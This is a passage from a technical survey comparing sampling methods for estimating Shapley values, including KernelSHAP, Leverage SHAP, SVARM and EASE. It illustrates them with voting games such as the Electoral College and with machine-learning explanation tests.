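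Two faster methods represent orders as points on a sphere. With three players, the six orders are the corners of a hexagon inscribed in a circle. Neighbouring corners differ by a swap of two adjacent players, and opposite corners are the reverse of each other. With n players, the sphere lies in n − 1 dimensions.

The first method, orthogonal spherical codes, draws n − 1 random directions at right angles to one another. It takes the points on the sphere in these directions and their opposites, and replaces each with the nearest order. This gives n − 1 pairs, each made up of an order and its reverse, and the pairs are well separated from one another. In a large game, two orders from perpendicular directions put at most about three quarters of all pairs of players in the same relative order.

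In the glove game, the method always gives two different reversed pairs. The table compares the method's variance with that of other samples of four orders.

| Four orders | Variance for A | Variance for B |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8/144 | 5/144 |
| Two independent reversed pairs | 4/144 | 4/144 |
| Orthogonal spherical codes | 2/144 | 2/144 |

The estimates are unbiased and satisfy efficiency. As with reversed pairs, the variance falls only if the contributions are negatively correlated overall. A larger sample consists of independent sets of 2(n − 1) orders, so its error still follows the square-root law.

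The second method starts from a Sobol sequence, a list of points that fills a cube very evenly, and maps the points to the sphere and then to joining orders. The discrepancy in the cube shrinks almost in proportion to 1/m when the number of dimensions is fixed. Mitchell and colleagues note that this rate does not carry over to the sphere or to joining orders, so Sobol permutations have no proven advantage in rate.

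Mitchell and colleagues also describe Sobol permutations as unbiased, which is true only with some randomness. A fixed sequence produces the same orders every time, so its error never averages out over repeated runs. Randomly shuffling the players' labels before each run fixes this. Both sphere methods took at most about two seconds to generate 1,000 orders for 200 players. In tests on prediction models, the orthogonal method was the more consistent of the two.

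## What is proved about using each sampled coalition for every player

Permutation sampling uses each evaluation to estimate the values of at most two players, the one who has just arrived and the one who arrives next. With 50 players, each evaluation therefore leaves at least 48 estimates unchanged. Coalition sampling uses every evaluated coalition in all n estimates.

### A weighted sum of worths

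Collecting the terms for each coalition's worth in the formula for player i's Shapley value gives

φᵢ = the sum, over all coalitions S, of cᵢ(S) × v(S).

C(n, s) is the number of coalitions with s members. For a coalition S of that size, the weight cᵢ(S) is 1/(s × C(n, s)) if player i is in S and −1/((n − s) × C(n, s)) if not. In the glove game, where A owns the only left glove, the coalition {A, B} has a weight of 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B and −1/3 for C. The coalitions {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C} contribute 1/6, −1/3 and 1/3 to B's value, which is therefore 1/6.

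A program estimates the sum by drawing coalitions with known probabilities q(S) and averaging cᵢ(S) × v(S)/q(S). Dividing by q(S) corrects for how often each coalition comes up, so the estimate is unbiased. Wang and Jia named the principle of using each sampled coalition for every player "maximum sample reuse" in 2023, when they applied it to the Banzhaf index.

*Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026) uses the simplest design, which evaluates the empty and full coalitions once and samples the others uniformly without replacement. This works poorly with many players. With 20 players, a single-member coalition has a weight of 1/20 in its member's Shapley value but only about a one in a million chance of being picked in any one draw. If it appears among m sampled coalitions, it moves that player's estimate by about 52,000/m times the coalition's worth.

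Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, derive a better design, which draws a size s with probability proportional to 1/√(s(n − s)) and then a random coalition of that size. They prove that, among designs that choose coalitions by size, this one minimizes their bound on the number of evaluations needed when the worths stay within fixed limits.

### The cost of using worths instead of differences

Adding the same constant to every coalition's worth does not change any marginal contribution, so the estimates from permutation sampling stay the same. The constant can change the estimates from a weighted sum, whose variance, as Witter and colleagues point out, depends on the squares of the worths themselves. These squares are usually much larger than the squared differences in worth between neighbouring coalitions. For example, a data point might change a classifier's accuracy from 0.900 to 0.901,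 and with a weighted sum that difference of 0.001 must be estimated from terms based on 0.9.

For their sampling design, Li and colleagues give the sum of all players' variances after m evaluations as

(K × the average of v(S)² − R)/m.

K depends only on n and is always below 10n. R is the sum of the squared differences between the players' exact values and an equal share of the total. In the glove game, K is 6 and R is 1/6. The table shows the total variance multiplied by the number of evaluations. That number excludes the empty and full coalitions, which every method here evaluates once.

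| Method | Original worths | 10 added to every worth | 1/3 subtracted from every worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1.83 | 642 | 1.17 |
| Weighted sum with complements | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Permutation sampling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adding 10 to every worth leaves the exact values unchanged, but the weighted sum then needs 350 times as many evaluations for the same accuracy. Subtracting v(∅) from every worth removes this constant, but v(∅) isn't always the best amount to subtract. Without the added 10, v(∅) is 0, and the best amount is 1/3, the average worth of the sampled coalitions.

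The method in the second row evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other players. For any player, the values of the two coalitions have weights of equal size and opposite sign, so a constant added to every coalition's value cancels.

### Separate averages

Kolpaczki and colleagues remove the constant in another way. They write a player's Shapley value as the average worth of coalitions with the player minus the average worth of coalitions without the player. Their algorithm, SVARM, estimates the two averages separately. The constant raises both averages by the same amount, so it cancels in the subtraction.

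SVARM alternates between two sampling rules. A coalition from the first updates the "with" average of each of its members, and a coalition from the second updates the "without" average of everyone outside it. The probabilities depend on coalition size and are the only ones that give every player the right mix of coalitions. After an initial 2n evaluations, T more evaluations give a variance of at most

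2Hₙ × (variance of worths with the player + variance of worths without)/T,

where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which grows like the logarithm of n.

Kolpaczki and colleagues compare this with a bound for permutation sampling that grows in proportion to n/T, and call the difference a significant improvement. The comparison treats the variance of worths and the variance of contributions as constants of similar size, but contributions often vary far less. Suppose all worths lie between 0 and 1 and extra players never lower them. The contributions in one order are then non-negative and add up to at most 1, and so do their squares. The variance of permutation sampling, averaged over players, is therefore below 1/T, however many players there are. In the election with 51 equal voters, each voter's variance is about 0.96/T with permutation sampling and about 4.5/T with SVARM. SVARM's bound is more useful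 for an individual player whose contributions vary widely in a large game.

Stratified SVARM makes a bigger difference. It keeps separate "with" and "without" averages for every coalition size, so each evaluation updates one average for every player. Its variance depends only on how much worths differ among coalitions of the same size. In the election, all coalitions of the same size have the same worth, so the estimates are exact once every average has one observation, which the algorithm's initial phase ensures with 511 evaluations.

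The method must store about n² averages, and its initial phase takes on the order of n log n evaluations. It also evaluates every coalition that contains one player or all but one player, since there are only 2n of these.

### Shapley values from a regression

Another approach fits a simple formula to the worths. It rests on a result that Charnes and colleagues published in 1988:

1. Give each player a number, and predict a coalition's worth as v(∅) plus the numbers of its members.
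2. Require all the numbers to add up to v(N) − v(∅).
3. For every coalition except the empty and full ones, square the difference between the predicted and actual worth and multiply it by 1/(C(n, s) × s × (n − s)).
4. Choose the numbers that make the sum of these terms as small as possible. They are the players' exact Shapley values.

In the glove game, all six coalitions in step 3 have the same weight. B and C are interchangeable, so both get the same number b, which leaves 1 − 2b for A. The squared differences add up to 1 − 4b + 12b², which is smallest at b = 1/6, so A gets 2/3.

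KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, evaluates only a sample of the coalitions and fits the numbers to those. It draws the sample with probabilities proportional to the weights in step 3, which favors very small and very large coalitions. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* calls this choice of probabilities heuristic and replaces it with one based on leverage scores, which measure how strongly a single observation can influence a regression.

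Computing leverage scores normally requires going through every row of the data, which here means 2ⁿ − 2 rows. The paper proves that a coalition of size s has leverage score 1/C(n, s). Sampling by leverage therefore means drawing a size from 1 to n − 1 with equal probability, then a random coalition of that size. The resulting method, Leverage SHAP, reweights the sampled coalitions so that on average they reproduce the full regression.

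The table compares the designs for 20 players. The middle design, by Li and colleagues, is the geometric mean of the other two.

| Sampling design | Draws with 1 or 19 members | Draws with 10 members |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 29.7% | 2.8% |
| Geometric mean | 18.5% | 4.0% |
| Leverage SHAP | 10.5% | 5.3% |

### The guarantee for Leverage SHAP

Let d be the permitted failure probability and f the permitted excess error of the fit. With a number of evaluations on the order of

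n log(n/d) + n/(fd),

Leverage SHAP finds numbers whose weighted squared error is at most 1 + f times the smallest possible, with probability at least 1 − d. This guarantee also limits the sum of the squared errors in the Shapley values to f × g times the sum of the squared exact values, where g measures how badly a linear formula fits the game.

Calculating g starts with subtracting from each coalition's worth an equal share of the total for each of its members. The value of g is then the weighted variation that the best linear formula leaves unexplained, divided by the variation it explains. In the glove game the formula explains a third of the variation, so g is 2. If every player always adds a fixed amount, g is 0 and the estimates are exact. In the election with equal voters, the formula explains none of the remaining variation, so g is undefined and this form of the guarantee does not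 apply.

The proof covers the case where the number of sampled coalitions of each size is random. The released program fixes these numbers in advance. Its developers believe the guarantee still holds but have not proved it. Chen and colleagues later proved guarantees for KernelSHAP too.

### When the regression is exact and when it is biased

If each player adds a fixed amount to any coalition it joins, the regression has no sampling error once the sample contains enough different coalitions to determine all n players' values. As few as n − 1 well-chosen coalitions are enough, because the values must also sum to a known total, which supplies the last equation.

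In other games, the estimates depend on which coalitions the program draws. KernelSHAP computes them by inverting one sample average, which measures how often players appear together, and multiplying the result by a second sample average, which involves the coalitions' worths. Both averages are unbiased, but the expected value of such a product is generally not the product of the expected values, so Covert and Lee could not establish whether KernelSHAP is unbiased.

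In *Shapley Values*, Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) conclude that the estimator is not unbiased, because any finite random sample has some chance of containing too few different coalitions for a unique solution. This reason is rather technical, since a program can keep sampling until a unique solution exists. They also prove that the distribution of the error approaches a bell curve and that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of draws. In their four-player example, the spread matched the theory well from 256 draws upwards, and the bias was negligible. But that game has only 14 coalitions to draw from, so the example provides little evidence about games large enough to need sampling.

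Covert and Lee's unbiased version calculates the first of the two averages exactly, because it does not depend on v, and estimates only the average involving the worths from the sample. This removes the bias but raises the variance so much that they recommend the original version. Liu and colleagues explain that the variance rises because the unbiased version is the plain weighted sum in another form, so it has sampling error even in a game where every player adds a fixed amount.

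### When complements help

KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP usually evaluate coalitions in complementary pairs. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that this makes the regression exact for a wider class of games, in which a coalition's worth is the sum of an amount for each player and an extra amount for each pair of players in it. The extra amount for players i and j counts towards v(S) if both are in S and towards the complement's worth if both are outside. Moving i from the complement into S therefore changes the difference between the two worths by the same amount wherever j is. This makes the difference a linear function of which players are in S, so the regression can fit it exactly. Sampling one joining order and its reverse also gives exact Shapley values for these games, which include the highway game.

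Pairs can also make the estimates worse. Covert and Lee prove that pairs improve the unbiased version if the game meets a certain condition. They also prove that a weaker condition holds for every game, but it concerns the averages that go into the calculation and doesn't guarantee better estimates of the Shapley values.

Li and colleagues show that, for the weighted sum, pairs reduce the total squared error if and only if K × the average of v(S) × v(complement of S), plus R, is positive. This always holds if the worths never change sign and at least one coalition and its complement both have non-zero worth. If a winning coalition in the 51-voter election is instead worth 1 and a losing one −1, complements add no information, so pairs double the variance for the same number of evaluations, as reversed orders do in this election.

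### Correcting a surrogate

A linear formula cannot describe every game, and a more flexible surrogate may fit better. Regression MSR, the method of Witter and colleagues, uses the linearity of the Shapley value to correct whatever the surrogate gets wrong. For any surrogate h,

φᵢ(v) = φᵢ(h) + φᵢ(v − h).

The method computes the first term exactly, which is fast when h is a linear formula or a decision tree. It estimates the second term with the weighted sum, replacing the worths with the residuals v(S) − h(S).

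For the glove game, the surrogate can be the game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains both A and B, and 0 otherwise. A small decision tree can represent this game, and its Shapley values for A, B and C are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. It differs from the glove game only in the worth of {A, C}, which is 0 in the surrogate and 1 in the glove game. That coalition's weights for A, B and C are 1/6, −1/3 and 1/6, and adding them to the surrogate's Shapley values gives the exact values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If the program estimates the correction from a sample, the total variance per evaluation is 0.83, compared with 1.83 without the surrogate.

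The correction also makes the result exact once the program has evaluated every coalition, however bad the surrogate is. *ShaplEIG* (2026) lists this as a property surrogate methods should have.

The estimate is unbiased if the surrogate is fixed before sampling. If the program fits trees to the same coalitions that it uses for the correction, the trees will already have reduced those residuals, so the correction is too small and the estimates stay too close to the surrogate's values. Cross-fitting solves this problem:

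1. Split the sampled coalitions into k parts.
2. For each part, fit a surrogate to all the other parts and compute its exact Shapley values.
3. Correct these with the residuals from the part left out.
4. Average the k results.

If the sample contains no repeats, the surrogate has not been fitted to any of the coalitions left out, so their residuals tend to be larger than those of the fitted coalitions. The program therefore counts the known residuals of the fitted coalitions exactly, and uses the left-out coalitions only to estimate the remaining residuals.

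For a linear surrogate without cross-fitting, the correction is exactly zero and the method becomes Leverage SHAP. Cross-fitting therefore matters mainly for trees. It was more accurate in 90 of 112 comparisons with trees, but in only 53 of 112 with linear surrogates.

Witter and colleagues prove that the total squared error depends on the sum of weighted squared residuals for the worst of the k surrogates. Their bound requires k²n/(fd) evaluations, where f now multiplies that sum. It therefore requires 25 times as many evaluations with the ten parts used in their tests as with two. This increase is probably an artifact of the proof, since splitting the sample into more parts lets each surrogate learn from more data.

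### A shared leading error

All these methods have a similar error, as Liu and colleagues prove. Each behaves as if it corrected some surrogate h, even if the program never constructs one. To a first approximation, the variance of player i's estimate after m evaluations is

the variance of cᵢ(S) × (v(S) − h(S))/q(S), divided by m.

In this formula, the methods differ only in their sampling probabilities q and surrogate h. The exact error also includes a remainder, which is small relative to the leading term once m is large enough. The table gives sufficient values of m, up to constant factors, if the worths are bounded and the leading term does not vanish.

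| Method | Surrogate | Evaluations for a small remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Zero | Any number: there is no remainder |
| Stratified SVARM | Average worth at each size, with and without the player | n log² n |
| KernelSHAP | Best linear formula | n log⁴ n |
| Leverage SHAP | Best linear formula | n log² n |
| Regression MSR | The fitted function | Any number, if the surrogate is fixed in advance |

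These requirements grow only slightly faster than n, but the logarithmic factors are large at realistic sizes. With 50 players, n log² n is about 765 and n log⁴ n is about 11,700, before multiplying by the unknown constants. For the two regression methods, the proof covers a version with a small penalty that keeps the solution stable.

The formula lets us compare methods without running them. The next table applies it to the election with 51 equal voters, where a winning coalition is worth 1 and a losing coalition is worth 0, and shows the total variance multiplied by the number of evaluations. The three weighted sums use the design of Li and colleagues, and no method uses complements.

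| Method | Total variance × evaluations |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 190 |
| Weighted sum after subtracting 1/2 from every worth | 95 |
| Permutation sampling | 49 |
| KernelSHAP | 38 |
| Weighted sum after subtracting s/51 from every worth | 25 |
| Leverage SHAP | 19 |
| Stratified SVARM | 0 |

The advantage of using each evaluation for every player therefore comes from combining it with a surrogate that removes most of the variation in the worths. The plain weighted sum also uses each evaluation for every player, but without a surrogate it needs almost four times as many evaluations as permutation sampling.

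The best sampling design also depends on the game. Li and colleagues' design has the best worst-case bound, but leverage sampling does better here with the same linear surrogate. Sampling each coalition with its complement would double the figures for KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP in this election, but in the glove game it halves the regression's leading error, from 0.67 to 0.33.

### Learning what to subtract

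Li and colleagues use the simplest surrogate, a constant. The best constant is the average worth under the sampling design, so their algorithm, Adalina, can estimate it without extra evaluations from the same coalitions that it uses for the Shapley values. Adalina stores only a few numbers per player. Li and colleagues prove that estimating the constant adds an error that shrinks with the square of the number of evaluations, so Adalina soon does almost as well as if it had known the best constant from the start.

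Adalina cannot simply add complements, because its subtraction would then be pointless: complements already cancel any constant. In the 51-voter election, Adalina's leading error is half that of the weighted sum with complements.

The tests used tree models on 12 datasets with between 32 and 3,072 features. Most runs had a budget of 1,000 evaluations per feature, but runs on the largest dataset had a budget of 20. Adalina consistently did well for the Banzhaf index and other relatives of the Shapley value. For the Shapley value itself, a newer unbiased version of KernelSHAP was sometimes much more accurate than Adalina.

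That version subtracts an amount proportional to the coalition's size. Li and colleagues suggest that this may fit the worths better than a constant does. In the election it does, reducing the figure from 95 to 25. They also prove that a program can subtract any function of coalition size without biasing the Shapley values, provided it treats the empty and full coalitions separately. Adalina does not yet use this option.

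### Learning where to sample

Liu and colleagues' method, EASE, chooses both the surrogate and the sampling probabilities to make the leading error small. It uses 20% of the budget on a pilot sample. It fits a first surrogate to this sample, gives more probability to coalition sizes with large weighted residuals, and repeats both steps twice. It then samples with the new probabilities and applies a cross-fitted correction.

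The correction resembles Regression MSR, but Regression MSR fixes its sampling probabilities in advance and gives all sampled worths equal weight when fitting its surrogate. EASE gives more weight to the coalitions whose residuals would cause the largest errors in the Shapley values.

Liu and colleagues first tested EASE on artificial games with 40 players. Each game assigned random amounts to single players, pairs and 1,600 larger groups, and a coalition earned the amounts of all the groups it contained. They compared EASE with Regression MSR and two other methods, using the same type of surrogate for both methods in each comparison. When the larger groups accounted for three quarters of the variance in the amounts, EASE had a lower error at every budget. Its advantage over Regression MSR shrank as single players and pairs became more important, because the simple surrogate then left less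 for better sampling to correct. Each curve averages ten runs on one random game, so the size of the advantage could differ in other games.

EASE with a simple surrogate also had the lowest error over most of the budget range in six machine-learning tests. The gains were clearest in two tests that valued training data from the 50 American states and in one that explained image classifications, and small in the three tests on tabular data. Exact values were infeasible to compute for the state data, so Liu and colleagues measured those errors against another sampling method's estimates from 200,000 evaluations.

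EASE still gives all coalitions of the same size the same probability. *ShapleyOG* (2026) notes that in the usual sampling schemes, too, a coalition's probability depends at most on its size, and that these schemes are fixed before any coalition's worth is computed. *ShaplEIG* instead chooses coalitions one at a time. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, and next evaluates the coalition expected to provide the most information about the Shapley values. Liu and colleagues' error formula does not yet cover such methods, because it assumes the sampling probabilities stay fixed during the final estimation.

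## Tests on voting and cost-sharing games with known exact values

When a game's exact Shapley values are known, researchers can measure an estimate's error instead of only bounding it. Large games with known values always have structure that makes the exact calculation possible, such as many identical players or small whole-number voting weights, so they may be easier to estimate than the games that need sampling.

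That is a bigger problem for the refined methods than for plain permutation sampling. Plain sampling follows the square-root law in every game, so a test only measures s, the standard deviation of a player's contributions. The accuracy of stratified samples and paired orders depends on other details of the game, such as how a contribution changes with the player's position, so these methods may do better in a regular game than in an irregular one.

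### Sampling the Electoral College

In *Values of Large Games, IV* (1960), Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley of the RAND Corporation used sampling to estimate Shapley values for the Electoral College. The players are states that cast all their electoral votes as a block, so a state's exact value is the probability that it is pivotal in a random joining order. The game presumably had 50 players, because the District of Columbia gained its electors only in 1961.

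Mann and Shapley compared several ways of drawing the orders. Matsui and Matsui, in *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games*, describe the "cycling scheme" that they found effective. It estimates one state at a time:

1. Put all the other states in a random order.
2. Rotate that order, moving the first state to the end each time, until the original order returns.
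3. Insert the chosen state at every possible position in every rotation, and count how often it is pivotal.

Take the earlier game in which four voters have 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes and the quota is 50. The largest voter is pivotal if the voters already present have between 10 and 49 votes. If the random order of the others is 30, 20, 10, the scheme gives:

| Order of the others | Votes present at the four entry points | Pivotal entry points |
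|---|---|---|
| 30, 20, 10 | 0, 30, 50, 60 | 1 |
| 20, 10, 30 | 0, 20, 30, 60 | 2 |
| 10, 30, 20 | 0, 10, 40, 60 | 2 |

The voter is pivotal in 5 of the 12 orders, which gives the exact value, 5/12. In this small game, any other random order would give the same answer. In a game with 51 players, one shuffle produces 51 × 50 = 2,550 orders. These orders overlap heavily, so they give a less precise estimate than 2,550 independent orders would, and the estimate still varies between shuffles. But the scheme removes all the variation that comes from the state's own position.

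### The exact calculation

Two years later, Mann and Shapley solved the game exactly for 51 players in *Values of Large Games, VI* (1962). Leech, in *Computing Power Indices for Large Voting Games* (2002), credits them with the method of generating functions, which counts coalitions without listing each one.

In a voting game, the Shapley formula uses only a coalition's size and its total votes, so coalitions that match on both can be counted together. We can count them by multiplying together a factor (1 + x·yʷ) for each of the other voters, where w is that voter's number of votes. Choosing 1 from a factor leaves the voter out, and choosing x·yʷ includes the voter, so the coefficient of xˢyᵗ in the expanded product is the number of coalitions with s members and t votes.

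For the largest voter in the example, counting votes in tens, the product is

(1 + xy³)(1 + xy²)(1 + xy) = 1 + x(y + y² + y³) + x²(y³ + y⁴ + y⁵) + x³y⁶.

The voter is pivotal when t is between 1 and 4. This holds for three coalitions with one member and two with two members. Each has a weight of 1/12 in the Shapley formula for a four-player game, so the value is again 5/12.

A program can carry out the multiplication one voter at a time in a table. For the Electoral College, the table counts subsets of 50 states by size and vote total. With 51 possible sizes and 270 possible totals below the quota, it has fewer than 14,000 entries. Building it takes at most about 700,000 additions per state. Matsui and Matsui report that by the late 1990s a closely related program computed the values and two other power indices in a few minutes on a workstation. Tannenbaum's *Power in Weighted Voting Systems*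 (1997) also used generating functions to compute the power of the states.

The method works because electoral votes are small whole numbers. Adding a digit to every vote count makes the table about ten times as large. The method can't be used on a black-box game because there is no table to build.

### Could sampling error explain the large-state bias?

Both RAND studies concluded that the Electoral College favors the larger states, whose share of the power is greater than their share of the electoral votes. The 1962 calculation was exact and had no sampling error, so its result shows that the direction of the 1960 finding was right.

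The bias is small enough for a modest sample to miss. Miller (2007), in *Voting Power in the U.S. Electoral College*, calls it "quite modest" and lists exact values for the electoral votes of the 2000s, when California had 55 of the 538. The last column below gives the number of plain random orders needed for the bias to equal two standard errors, roughly the point at which a sample can reliably detect it.

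| State's votes | Share of votes | Exact value | Bias | Orders to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 10.22% | 11.04% | +0.81 points | about 5,900 |
| 34 | 6.32% | 6.50% | +0.18 points | about 76,000 |
| 10 | 1.86% | 1.82% | −0.03 points | about 590,000 |
| 3 | 0.56% | 0.54% | −0.02 points | about 730,000 |

With 1,000 plain orders, California's standard error would be about one percentage point, larger than the bias. The largest states of the 1960s had fewer votes than California has had since, so their advantage was harder to detect. Under the 1970s apportionment, a state with 45 votes had an exact value of about 8.8% and a vote share of 8.4%. Detecting that gap takes about 15,000 orders.

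These figures don't reflect two advantages Mann and Shapley had. Their cycling scheme gets more accuracy from each shuffle, and a pattern across several large states is easier to see than the bias of one. Miller calls their estimates good, but sampling error could still easily have obscured the size of the bias, especially for the small states, which each lose at most a few hundredths of a percentage point.

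### Owen's approximation

Guillermo Owen approximated the values without sampling. He used the integral described earlier, in which every other player is present with probability q. The total votes present are then a sum of many independent random amounts, so they roughly follow a bell curve. The probability that a state is pivotal is the area under this curve between the quota minus the state's votes and the quota itself. Averaging that area over q gives the approximate Shapley value. The computation per state hardly depends on the number of players.

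Owen (1975), in *Evaluation of a Presidential Election Game*, applied this method to a much larger game whose players are the individual citizens. He could not compute exact values for that game, so he judged the likely error from the method's error in the Electoral College. With the electoral votes in Miller's table, the formula gives California 0.1106 instead of the exact 0.1104, an error of about 0.2%, and gives a state with three votes 0.00543 instead of 0.00540, an error of about 0.4%. Permutation sampling would need about 1.4 million orders to reduce California's standard error to the same level, and about 12 million for the three-vote state.

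Owen also found a strong bias towards larger states, but he compared the power of citizens, while the RAND studies compared states. *"One Man, One Vote" Part 1* (De Mouzon, Laurent and colleagues, 2020) reproduces his results. For the 1960 census, a citizen of New York had about 3.3 times the power of a citizen of the District of Columbia. An error of half a percent is too small to account for a ratio that large.

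Owen's method is less accurate when a few members hold most of the votes, because the vote total no longer follows a bell curve. Leech measured the error by comparing the method with a more accurate version that goes through every coalition of the largest members and uses the bell curve only for the rest. In the 178-member International Monetary Fund, Owen's method was 0.3% too high for the United States and up to 1.9% too high for the others. Treating the United States separately cut the others' errors to below 0.1%. In an artificial game with 100 players, where one had 29% of the votes and another 20%, Owen's method overstated the second player's value by 15%. Unlike sampling error, this error does not shrink with more computing time unless the user changes the method.

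### Using the order of the votes

A state with more votes never has less power, but estimates from a random sample can put two states in the wrong order. Matsui and Matsui propose averaging neighbouring estimates until none is out of order. If a state with 11 votes has an estimate of 0.018 and one with 10 votes has 0.020, both get 0.019. This keeps the total the same and gives the most likely values, given the sample, that respect the order.

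Ushioda and colleagues build the voters' ranking by weight into the sampling by sharing the credit for each joining order among the heaviest voters. They tested their method on the Electoral College with 100 runs at each sample size. To reach the same accuracy as their method, plain sampling needed 2.7 times as many joining orders for the largest state, 69 times as many for the 26th-largest and 65 times as many for the smallest.

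However, their method takes about five times as long as plain sampling to process each order. Overall, it is around 13 times faster for the smaller states but slower for the largest one, which has the clearest bias.

### Five standard test games

Castro Cantalejo and colleagues tested permutation sampling in 2009 on games that later researchers have reused. Four have 100 players, and the first has 51:

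- Weighted voting: the Electoral College with the votes of the 1970s.
- Equal voting: each player has one vote, and 51 votes win.
- Shoes: half the players own a left shoe and half a right shoe, and a coalition is worth its number of pairs.
- Airport: the players share the cost of a runway, and a coalition pays for the longest one that any member needs. Costs run from 1 to 10.
- Ring: the players are the customers around a source described earlier, who pay 101 for a link to the source and 1 for a link to a neighbour.

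Illés and Kerényi give the standard error of plain sampling in each game, for samples of 100,000 to 10 million orders. The table scales their figures to one million orders. It covers the largest state in weighted voting, a player with the highest cost in the airport game, and any player in the other games.

| Game | Exact value | Standard error | As a share of the value | Orders for a 1% standard error |
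|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| Weighted voting | 0.088 | 0.0003 | 0.3% | about 100,000 |
| Airport | 0.29 | 0.0013 | 0.4% | about 190,000 |
| Equal voting | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1.0% | about 990,000 |
| Ring | 2 | 0.081 | 4.1% | about 16 million |

Across the five games, the number of orders needed for the same relative accuracy varies by a factor of more than 1,600, although four of the games have the same number of players.

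Three of these games (equal voting, shoes and the ring) don't need sampling. All the players in each game have the same value by symmetry, so dividing the total by 100 gives the exact answer. The games are still fair tests of plain sampling, which doesn't use the symmetry.

### Gains from stratified sampling

Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues (2017), in *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling*, divided the sample by position and gave more of it to the positions where contributions vary most. The gains averaged around 30% and exceeded 80% in the best case. If these gains are reductions in variance, the method needs about 30% fewer sampled orders on average for the same accuracy, and more than 80% fewer in the best case.

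Sampling equal numbers from all positions removes the variance that comes from position. That is all of the variance in equal voting but only a few percent in the shoes game. In the shoes game, the owner of a left shoe adds 1 if more right shoes than left shoes are already present, which happens in about half the orders whether the player comes early or late.

Illés and Kerényi, citing the 2017 paper, call the ring game "totally resistant to stratification", but that seems too strong. A customer who joins early usually has no neighbour present and adds 101, while one who joins late usually has both and adds −99. The average contribution falls steadily from 101 in first place to about −97 in 99th. Sampling every position equally often should therefore remove about half of the variance.

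### Where paired orders did worse

Illés and Kerényi's ergodic sampling uses trial orders to learn how to pair each order with another that offsets its error. They tested it on the five games above and three more, with five combinations of budget and number of trial orders for each game. They ran every combination 1,000 times and gave plain sampling the same amount of computation.

The abstract reports that errors fell by almost 60% on average in five of the eight games. That figure matches the results from the best of the five combinations for each of those games. The method did worse than plain sampling in 18 of the 40 combinations overall. The table shows some results for the ring and voting games. A ratio above 1 means the method had a larger standard error than plain sampling.

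| Game | Total budget (contributions) | Trial orders | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1.7 million | 100 | 0.85 |
| Ring | 1.7 million | 1,000 | 3.19 |
| Ring | 4 million | 1,000 | 0.57 |
| Equal voting | 2 million | 50 | 1.43 |
| Equal voting | 2 million | 1,000 | 2.42 |
| Equal voting | 10 million | 1,000 | 1.11 |
| Weighted voting | 600,000 | 1,000 | 1.95 |
| Weighted voting | 4 million | 100 | 0.96 |

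The worst result, 3.19, comes from using too many contributions for learning. With 1,000 trial orders, the search for good pairs used about 1.67 million of the 1.7 million contributions, leaving only 33,000 for the estimate. The pairs it found were excellent, as the result with 4 million contributions shows.

In equal voting, the method can also fail when it has too few trial orders to learn from. A voter is pivotal in one order in a hundred, so there is a 60% chance that the voter is pivotal in none of 50 trial orders. Every possible swap then scores the same, and the algorithm leaves the positions as they are. Each order becomes its own partner, which doubles the variance and raises the standard error by a factor of about 1.41. With more trials the algorithm finds a harmless pairing, but the pairing gains almost nothing, so the computation spent on learning is wasted.

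In the weighted voting game, the correlation between partners, which should be as negative as possible, was −0.03 after 250 trial orders and +0.14 after 9,500. Illés and Kerényi call this result shocking but do not explain it.

They had more success there with a rule chosen by hand. It splits each order of the 51 states into thirds and moves the last third to the front, twice, to produce a set of three orders. This reduced the standard error for the largest state by about 10% in samples of a million. That is close to the limit for three orders, because the best any such set can do is ensure that the state is pivotal in at most one of them. Mann and Shapley's cycling scheme takes the same idea much further by trying the state in every position.

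Paired orders did best in two of the added games. If a coalition is worth the number of pairs its members can form, a player adds 1 when arriving in an even position and 0 otherwise. The algorithm learned to match odd positions with even ones, and the error disappeared. If a coalition is worth the square of its size, the best combination cut the error by 83%. In both games, a player's contribution depends only on position, so it is doubtful that gains this large would carry over to less regular games.

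### Which features predict a large error

For plain sampling, the relative error depends on the ratio of s to the exact value. The ratio is 1 in the shoes game, 10 in equal voting and about 40 in the ring.

It can be large when a player rarely contributes anything, as with voters whose exact values are small. The airport game has the same problem to a lesser degree. A player with the highest cost adds nothing in nine orders out of ten, because another player with the same cost has already arrived.

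The ring has a large ratio for a different reason. Its customers nearly always change the cost, but contributions of 101 and −99 almost cancel, leaving an exact value of only 2. The same problem can occur in any game where a player sometimes helps and sometimes harms. A pilot sample will usually reveal it, but is less reliable for rare contributions.

Illés and Kerényi suggest using entropy, which measures how evenly a player's contributions are spread over their possible values, to judge whether pairing will help. In their tests, pairing gained little in the two voting games and the airport game, where most contributions are zero. But entropy does not predict the size of plain sampling's error. The shoes game has the smallest relative error of the five games and the ring has the largest, although contributions in both are spread almost evenly over their possible values.

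## Tests on machine-learning models with known exact values

Prediction models are less regular than elections or cost-sharing problems, but some still have exact Shapley values to test against. The usual test is to explain a single prediction. The players are the model's n input features, and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S keep their actual values.

### Filling in the missing features

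Most models need a value for every feature, so the definition of v must specify what replaces the features outside S. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, list three rules:

- Baseline: each missing feature takes a fixed value.
- Marginal: v(S) is the average prediction when the missing features take values from other rows of the data, whatever the features in S are.
- Conditional: v(S) is the average prediction over values of the missing features that fit the known ones.

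Each rule defines a different game with different Shapley values. A test that used one rule for the exact values and another for the estimates would count the difference between the games as sampling error. This can easily happen with TreeSHAP, a fast exact method for models built from decision trees. Mayer and Wüthrich point out that its results usually differ from those of sampling methods, mainly because TreeSHAP follows the conditional rule and sampling methods typically don't. A version of TreeSHAP for the marginal rule avoids the problem.

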